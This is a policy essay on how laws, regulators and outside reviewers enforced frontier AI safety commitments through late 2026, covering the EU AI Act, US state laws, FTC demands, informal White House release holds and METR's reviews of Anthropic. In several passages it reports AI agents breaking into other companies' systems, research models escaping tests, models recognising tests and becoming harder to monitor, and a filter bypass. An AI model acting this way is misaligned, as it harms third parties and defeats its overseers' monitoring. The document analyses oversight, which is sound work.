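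Voluntary commitments may even give officials a reason to delay binding rules. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department in 2024 when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". That reply is weak evidence that the agreements caused a delay, since the department might have had no plans to legislate anyway.

Laws also influence how companies act on voluntary commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Some of what looks like companies keeping their promises is therefore early compliance with the law. A company's attitude can also change when a commitment acquires legal weight. Meta had joined the Seoul commitments, but in July 2025 it refused to sign the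 EU code, objecting that parts of it went beyond the AI Act.

A law that makes a voluntary framework binding can preserve the framework's weaknesses. California can penalize a developer for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a framework provides that the company "may consider" a pause, the company can continue training without violating it. A more careful developer that names an exact threshold takes on more legal risk. The EU code reduces this problem by specifying what a framework must contain.

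## Laws with penalties and their enforcement so far

The European Commission can fine a frontier developer far more than any American state can, and it can order a model off the European market, but in its first four months with these powers it has mostly requested information.

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. The law firm WSGR lists the AI Office's powers from least to most severe.

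| Step | What the Commission can do | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand documents and answers | Requests in August, more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November |
| Evaluation | Obtain access to a model and test it | None announced |
| Correction | Require a provider to comply or to reduce a risk | None announced |
| Restriction | Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | A spokesman's warning in September |
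| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Commission can fine a provider just for giving misleading answers or refusing access to its model, without first completing every enforcement step. It may evaluate a model when the provider's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand that a provider reduce such a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

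Under the Act, a provider may also offer to take certain measures during talks about a systemic risk. The Commission can then make that offer legally binding in a single decision, without new legislation, and close the matter.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. This deadline matters less each month because companies keep replacing their older models.

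### Four months of questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complicated than the title suggested. He had found the office very cooperative until then. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duty to assess and reduce that risk.

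Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the European Commission sent requests about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. It sent the safety requests to some developers of the most advanced models, which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, declined to name. She wanted to know how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

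Virkkunen said some providers received no safety request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The AI Office calls such contacts "technical compliance dialogues" and, according to WSGR, prefers to start with them. A company may well admit a fault sooner in a conversation than in an investigation. But the conversations leave no public record, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company changed its practices or just explained them well.

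The Commission's tone sharpened after the summer's break-ins. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

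In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If the Commission publishes the answers on changed practices, they could be the best evidence yet of whether the Act has altered anything inside a laboratory.

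By early December the Commission had announced no formal breach findings or fines under these rules. That is weak evidence that the Act is ineffective, because the Commission took more than two years to impose its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It gained its powers over the largest platforms in August 2023 and fined X €120 million in December 2025. The Commission also has to decide whether the AI Act covers research models that escape from tests.

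Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. They noted that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify figures such as computation and test results. The answers to the Commission's questions are also declarations, which is a good reason to test at least one model soon.

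### California, New York and Illinois

Only California's law, SB 53, has been in force long enough to have an enforcement record. It took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

California's Attorney General appears not to have sued anyone under SB 53, but there has been at least one public allegation of a breach. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required, Fortune reported. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and The Midas Project read the framework as requiring, at that level, safeguards against the model deceiving or undermining its developer. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, which it did not believe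 this model could do. The Attorney General's office would not confirm whether it was investigating.

OpenAI's defence shows a difficulty in enforcing rules that companies write themselves. Under SB 53, a company accused of breaking an ambiguous rule can claim to know what the rule was intended to mean, because the company wrote it. If a legislature had written the rule, the company could only argue about its meaning. A judge would not have to accept the company's explanation, but an Attorney General with limited staff might prefer to pursue a clearer case.

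Companies can also choose which promises to put under the law. Anthropic keeps a legal document, its "frontier compliance framework," separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, complained that the framework is weaker than the policy and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Dario Amodei, who defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility and said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Both may be right, since a company can support a strict law and still have its lawyers write a framework that is hard to violate.

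New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks. They will have 72 hours to report critical incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline could matter if an AI agent is still active in someone else's computers when the report arrives. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

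Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

It is less certain what an auditor will be able to conclude. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for a federal law from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), distinguishes between whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. ARI objects that the state laws set no standard of adequacy, so an auditor could give a clean report to a company that follows a weak plan, as may have happened with outside certification in the American chemical industry. Still, an audit can reveal that a company never ran a test it had promised.

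The state laws may not remain in force in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A leaked draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz doubts it would be better than no bill. ARI's proposal would let states pass laws stricter than a federal minimum.

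### South Korea's grace period and Japan's law without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It includes rules on explaining high-impact decisions. It also requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to report the results to the science ministry. California uses the same threshold, and both laws may exclude some leading models.

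The act's highest fine, 30 million won (about $20,000), applies to a company that fails to tell users they are dealing with AI, fails to appoint a required local representative, or ignores a corrective order. A developer that skips its risk assessment therefore faces no immediate fine. The ministry would have to investigate and order the developer to comply, and could fine it only if it disobeyed.

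The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, to give companies time to adapt, so none are likely before late January 2027. During this period it plans to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving loss of life. The absence of fines so far is therefore not evidence of how well companies comply.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, imposes no fines. It calls for companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then give advice and guidance. The government can embarrass a company by publicising its conduct, but it cannot use the act to punish the company or stop a model.

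The Japanese government tried this kind of pressure in January 2026, when it asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people and began an inquiry. X restricted the feature, but regulators in several other countries, some with power to fine or block the service, were pressing it at the same time, so it is unclear how much the Japanese request contributed.

### What the largest fines would cost OpenAI

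OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, according to press reports. That is roughly $1.5 million an hour, day and night. The EU bases its limit on worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, so a fine imposed in 2026 could reach

0.03 × $13 billion = $390 million

| Law | Highest fine | Share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue | Time OpenAI needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $390 million | 3% | 11 days |
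| New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.02% | 2 hours |
| California's SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.008% | 40 minutes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | About $20,000 | 0.00015% | 50 seconds |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | None | 0 | 0 |

The European limit rises with a company's revenue, while the others are fixed. On 2025 figures, the European maximum for OpenAI is $390 million, equal to California's maximum for 390 violations. If OpenAI's revenue doubled, the European limit would rise to $780 million, while California's would still be $1 million per violation.

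Under the European formula, the maximum fine for a small provider, with a turnover below €500 million, is the fixed sum of €15 million, because 3% of its turnover would be less. A provider with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to 15% of it, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

Under the deterrence condition, the maximum fine of $390 million would outweigh a $40 million gain from skipping safety tests if the chance of detection and punishment were just over 10%. But regulators seldom impose maximum fines on first offenders.

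An order to withdraw models from the market could cost a company more than any fine. If a fifth of OpenAI's revenue came from the EU (an invented figure) and the Commission kept all its models off the market for three months, OpenAI would lose $650 million in sales. But the order would more likely cover one model, and OpenAI could move customers to another within a day, so the loss might be small. The threat would be greatest if the order covered the company's newest model while its rivals' newest models were still on sale.

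### What METR could check at Anthropic

Fines for breaking a safety framework have little effect if officials know only what the company tells them. METR's review of risk reports that Anthropic publishes under its own policy is the best public evidence of how much a company's own account can leave out.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July, including one that the company has no plans to release. Its section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably stop other kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe. The report also lists reasons it might be wrong, such as models recognising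 tests more often than Anthropic believes. It rates the risk as low, up from very low in February.

An outsider can follow this argument and look for gaps in it, but most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests and monitoring. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is not independent because Anthropic developed Claude.

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their conclusion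 offers little reassurance about later models, because the capability limits it mainly relies on disappear as models improve.

The reviewers read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, even if every sentence in that version was true. A ban on false statements, like the one in SB 53, does not address this problem.

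METR's review was also only a partial verification. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion but not whether Anthropic had described the evidence correctly. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. Still, a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish is in a weaker position than an inspector with statutory power.

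METR had much more access for its second study. In November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the July models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. A company and a reviewer can honestly disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and under a framework the company wrote, the company makes the final decision.

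METR had greater access for the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points they would most want to check.

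Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because publishing a method of speeding up AI research could speed up the race. A government inspector would avoid much of this problem by examining the evidence in confidence and acting on it without publishing it. ARI wants standing teams of federal examiners inside the largest developers, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the biggest banks, to check whether each company has run its tests. It also wants the models tested directly, to find out whether the company has missed something.

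Outside review has had some effect even without such powers. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report. The criticism improved the written argument, but whether it changed how Anthropic built or guarded its models is unclear.

Disclosure has also exposed a fault that no regulator had found. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on conversations with contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this, but during that time its public account made the safeguards sound better than they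 were, and outsiders learned of the gap only after it had closed.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits under older laws

The most active American investigation relies on the general federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, not on an AI law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, began looking into AI companies in the summer. It made the investigation public on 30 September, one day after the companies' leaders signed the White House accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

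On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that an agency can issue before it sues. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). In more than 50 pages each, the FTC asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations.

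The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what happened in their laboratories. If so, it would need to show that a company made a misleading statement that matters to customers, not that an AI law covers an unreleased model. A company that called its testing environment secure would face greater legal risk than one that had said nothing, so this kind of enforcement may lead companies to promise less.

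The FTC's power to punish is also more limited than its power to investigate. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on deceptive practices. It must obtain an order, often by settlement, before it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. These orders often last 20 years and can require outside assessments, which might be more useful than a fine in this case.

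State attorneys general have used similar laws. A group of them sued OpenAI on the same day as the FTC's demands, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. Their case concerns a product already in public use, so state officials can find injured users and read the advertisements. It will probably reveal little about the safety of research models.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

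The groups must first show that they are entitled to sue, which under this California law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by spending its own resources to counter the practice, so the nonprofits may be able to sue. Getting a remedy will be harder, because no statute specifies which models a judge should stop or when their developers could resume. The executives' warnings help show that the danger is serious, but the companies can reply that they also called for legislation, which implies that current law does not forbid what they are doing.

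The break-in at Hugging Face has also led to a lawsuit, which Bot Mutiny lists in its tracker of incidents involving OpenAI's agents. A claim of this kind has an identifiable victim and a specific event, and ordinary negligence law has no exemption for pre-release research. American computer crime law fits less well, because it generally requires intentional access, and OpenAI can argue that nobody there intended its agent to enter another company's systems. Neither this suit nor Public Citizen's appears to have produced a judgment by early December.

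### Holding back models without a published rule

ARI claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". It gives no examples alongside the claim, and it is campaigning for a federal law that would replace such interventions. News reports from the summer support much of the claim.

The clearest case began in June 2026, when the government directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two models it had just launched, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline to comply. In the Associated Press report *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, O'Brien (2026) describes this as an effective ban by the Commerce Department. Two weeks later the department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented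 as the safer version, remained unavailable.

OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. At the administration's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom officials had approved. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold and that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews.com, cited two unnamed people who said that the government had begun choosing which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true if officials never formally approve a release but companies wait until officials have no objection.

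ARI's word "regularly" is a little strong for this evidence, which covers two episodes in June and a broader practice described by anonymous sources. "Preventing" also needs qualification, because in both June cases the government delayed or narrowed a release rather than permanently prohibiting it. The part about criteria is better supported. An executive order signed earlier that month had created a voluntary framework for vetting models for up to 30 days before release, but officials had not finished the framework when they intervened. They finalised it in August. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public could not read any criteria it might contain.

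Secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the government was right. Officials had a real concern, since Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed Amazon's analysis of Fable and found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models. He said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action. The decision to release the more powerful model first, even to a restricted group, is hard to explain without knowing what officials were measuring.

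The same power could be used to punish a company for its politics. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Trump had told agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic is fighting the dispute in court. These reports don't prove that the dispute influenced the June directive, but without published criteria the government cannot easily show that it didn't. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

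Courts may not help companies much. A company can challenge an order, but if it agrees to a request, there may be no official decision to contest. The rule about foreign nationals resembles export control, under which the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. Congress has exempted most decisions under export control law from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenge would be harder if the department relied on that law. A company that depends on government contracts, or is preparing to sell shares to the public, has further reasons not to contest an order or request.

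These interventions have affected more than the timing of releases. In September, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a report that the administration wanted American systems secured before the companies shared new models with partners abroad. Several developers had voluntarily promised in 2023 to let Britain's AI institute test their models before release. An informal request from one government can therefore delay testing that companies promised to another, and neither the request nor the promises include a way to resolve the conflict.

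In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, co-led by the FTC's chairman, announced that the whole industry must immediately report and fix safety incidents. Curi calls this a mandate and a response to Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. The requirement covers more companies than SB 53 and has a shorter deadline, but an announcement by a White House body cannot by itself create a fine. Companies will probably comply anyway, given what happened in June.

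This informal power has had more immediate effect than any of the statutes. It took two of the most advanced models in the world offline within days, while the AI Act and SB 53 have not yet led to any fines. Speed is the best argument for it, because a government that discovers a dangerous ability in a new model may not have time to hold hearings. Officials might also have good reason to keep some tests secret, so that developers cannot train a model to pass them.

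ARI's own proposal suggests that a government can still act quickly without secrecy. Named senior officials could halt a model's development or release immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was already happening or imminent. Officials could show a judge confidential test results without publishing them. Under such a rule, the Commerce Department would have had three days after the June directive to explain to a judge why it had to block Fable.

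## National strategies and charters: what governments carried out

The June directive that took Fable 5 offline had immediate effects but no published criteria. National AI strategies, by contrast, tend to be public, but it is hard to find out what governments did after publishing them.

Carrying out the promised act is the easiest part. A ministry can publish a promised report and have nobody working on the subject a year later. It can also open an office that lasts for decades without changing how any company builds AI. Changes in how developers behave matter most for safety and are the hardest to prove.

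### Forty-five instructions to federal agencies

In 2022 Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University checked whether US federal agencies had carried out two executive orders and a statute on AI. The orders, both from President Trump's first term, covered American leadership in AI and trustworthy AI in government. The statute was the AI in Government Act of 2020. The researchers divided the three texts into 45 requirements and looked for public evidence that agencies had met each one, but could verify fewer than 40% of them.

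One order required agencies to publish lists of their uses of AI. Nearly half had not, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. The other order led to an instruction that regulators publish plans describing their existing powers over AI, and about 88% of the agencies examined had not.

Some agencies may have met other requirements without reporting it, so the true figure could be higher than 40%. But the requirements were legal instructions to the government's own staff, which should be easier to carry out than a strategy that depends on private companies. Agencies faced no penalty for ignoring them, and many had no senior official in charge of AI.

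The lists of AI uses later became a modest success. Congress wrote the requirement into law in December 2022, and agencies disclosed more than 1,700 uses in 2024. The second Trump administration kept the lists. They have little effect on AI developers because they cover how the government uses AI, not how companies build it.

### A reporting duty that lasted less than fifteen months

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training models above a set computation threshold to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their protection of the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the act to compel these reports.

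That September, the department proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. The Republican Party had promised in its election platform to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

The government therefore did at least part of what it had promised, but the reporting duty did not last. Its effect on developers is unknown because the reports were confidential. A company that must show officials its test results has some reason to test more carefully, but the order did not require models to pass the tests. SB 53 keeps the order's computation threshold.

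The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration's Commerce Department set up at about the same time, in November 2023, has also survived. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models before release. The Trump administration could have closed it, because no statute required it to exist, but in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and refocused it on national security and American competitiveness.

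### The AI Action Plan and the bills in Congress

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended more than 90 federal actions. Few had deadlines, so it is difficult to call any of them late. Trump signed three related orders on the day the plan was published, covering data centres, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in models the government buys.

The order on bias gave the White House budget office 120 days to write guidance for agencies, and the office took about three weeks longer. The guidance, issued in December 2025, told agencies to put terms on accuracy and ideological neutrality into their contracts for language models, so a supplier that broke those terms could lose its contract. The government can evidently turn a line in a plan into an enforceable duty when it wants to. Here it did so for a political priority, using its power as a customer. Companies that do not sell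 to the government have no duties under the guidance.

The plan's passage on interpretability led to a research programme. Another passage asked the renamed institute to evaluate Chinese models, and the institute published a study of DeepSeek within about ten weeks. The study found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. This counts as carrying out the plan, though the study puts only indirect pressure on DeepSeek, by warning users.

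Biden's order did not survive a change of president, which the plan has not yet had to do. But the current administration's priorities have changed. It came to power promising to remove obstacles to AI, and in 2026 it began vetting models and demanding incident reports, outside the plan. A national plan can thus remain formally in force while the government makes the policy that matters elsewhere.

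Members of Congress have proposed more permanent measures. One 2026 bill would create an AI Safety Board. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced another, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. The magazine Reason reported in November that the act would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it.

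Congress has passed neither bill, so neither is binding. If a statute established the board, a new president could not abolish it by signing an order, but could leave its seats empty or ask Congress to cut its budget. To enforce the ban, officials would have to show that a system had the forbidden traits, though a list of traits is easier to apply than the word "superintelligence" alone.

### The British institute

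In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the UK government promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning very capable AI whose aims conflict with people's. Hardly any other government had made such a statement. The strategy offered only vague plans for officials to watch for new dangers and work with researchers to understand how to prevent catastrophes, and it gave this work no dedicated body or budget.

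In 2023, Rishi Sunak's government gave £100 million to a taskforce on advanced models, and that November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The 2021 sentence may have helped officials who already cared about the subject, but the release of ChatGPT in 2022 is a much better explanation for the timing and the money.

The institute has operated under three prime ministers from two parties. Labour took power in July 2024 and renamed it the AI Security Institute the following February. Ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and a government reorganisation then replaced the department that had housed the institute.

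At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, the Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, praised his Conservative predecessor Sunak for founding the institute and called it "a global asset", according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In October, HM Treasury had presented an AI package as a way to spread the benefits of AI, help British firms grow and protect the country from threats (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The institute's share was £120 million, according to *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026).

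The institute's effect on companies is harder to show. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Companies may not repair the flaws that testers find, but some have described repairs. In September 2025 the company OpenAI reported that the institute had found more than a dozen flaws in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The American institute had found two security flaws in an OpenAI agent that together could have let an attacker take control of the agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic rebuilt part of its filtering system after government testers found a general way around it.

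These repairs are the best evidence that a national AI programme has changed what developers do. But the companies reported the repairs themselves, and would have wanted to make each one anyway once they knew about the flaw. There appears to be no public case in which the British institute persuaded a developer to abandon a model, or to delay one for long, against the developer's commercial interest.

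It cannot compel companies to give it access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it depends on their goodwill, and they describe this arrangement as under threat. In September the White House reportedly asked for models to be held back from British testers, which suggests that a US administration can undermine a voluntary arrangement even after it has survived several British governments.

### The bill that Labour promised

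Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out the British government's planned legislation, the government said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the law would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. Ministers then postponed the bill repeatedly, as the government sought AI investment and waited to see what the Trump administration would do.

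By October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports his argument that Britain has already effectively banned superintelligence. Narayan said the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

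The first is a fact about infrastructure that the government is trying to change. The second is an overstatement, according to John Buyers, a CMS lawyer whom Breese quotes. English law restricts copying protected works to train a model, which makes training expensive, but a developer may use its own material or pay for licences. If it copies without permission, the usual consequence is a civil suit by the owner. British law also lets researchers copy works for non-commercial computer analysis if they have lawful access to them.

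Copyright law also addresses a different harm. A developer that licensed all its training text could train a dangerous model without testing it, and the owners of the text would have no copyright claim. A developer that trains abroad may escape the restriction on training. Breese gives the example of Getty Images, which sued the British company Stability AI over the use of Getty's photographs. Getty dropped the claim about training because there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

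Two parliamentary committees have disagreed with the minister. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new law and a single independent regulator with power to punish (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The committee observed that existing laws mostly apply when someone uses an AI system, so responsibility falls on users rather than designers. No British regulator can test a model before release or stop a release it considers too dangerous.

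Most of the evidence behind this recommendation concerns present harms. The committee's full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), discusses sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, facial recognition in public places, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action. A law limited to these cases might not cover research models. But the committee wants duties at every stage of an AI system's life, including design and development, and prior approval for some high-risk systems. Those requirements could reach further than any rule now in force in Britain.

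In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) focused on frontier models. It identified ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of any power to obtain a model for testing, independently check a company's safety claims, require incident reports or halt a release. It also listed weak controls on training and internal use. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when its safety assessment differs from the government's.

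There is a reasonable case against compelling access. Companies let the institute test their models partly because its experts are useful to them, and they may share less with an inspector who can punish them. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might respond by launching there late. If the American government forbade testing that the British government required, the developer would have to choose between the two markets, and Britain's is smaller.

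However, the voluntary system is weakest when a company is in a hurry or has something to hide, which is when a government most needs to see the model. A narrow law could keep routine testing voluntary but let the government compel access if necessary, as the EU's AI Act already does.

### Four guardrails without a law

The government had two months to answer the human rights committee. It missed the 14 November deadline, according to *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), a letter from campaigners published by one of its signatories. A late reply is a small failing, but it illustrates how little force a parliamentary recommendation has, even one with a deadline.

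Burnham changed his tone on 30 November, when he told the hearing that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. He quoted a letter from the institute warning that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out four "guardrails" for international agreement. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

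Burnham hopes to turn these guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The transparency guardrail assigns responsibility to developers, but it uses the word "quick" instead of setting a deadline. He suggested to the committee that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, which would be a far more useful commitment if the final text included it. For now, he has asked companies to be responsible and offered them the institute's help.

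The government used different language in the same announcement when it intended to bind someone. It promised to pass a cyber security bill requiring providers of essential services, such as health, energy and water, to report serious attacks within 24 hours or risk larger fines. The bill would also cover data centres. The reporting duty would help if somebody attacked a data centre, but it is not designed for cases where a developer's own model has attacked somebody else. Ministers offered only an amendment committing them to review whether the rules should apply to the government's own services.

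*The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the UK government had still not committed to new AI laws as of 1 December. The most concrete new domestic institution is a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair. Prime ministers create and abolish such committees as they please, but this one could still be where ministers finally agree on a bill.

### China's targets and the rules that followed

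China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017. The plan set targets for the value of the AI industry in 2020, 2025 and 2030, along with legal and ethical targets for the same years. By 2020, China was to have initial ethical norms and rules in some areas. By 2025, it was to have the beginnings of a legal system for AI and the ability to assess and control AI's safety. By 2030, that legal system was to be more complete.

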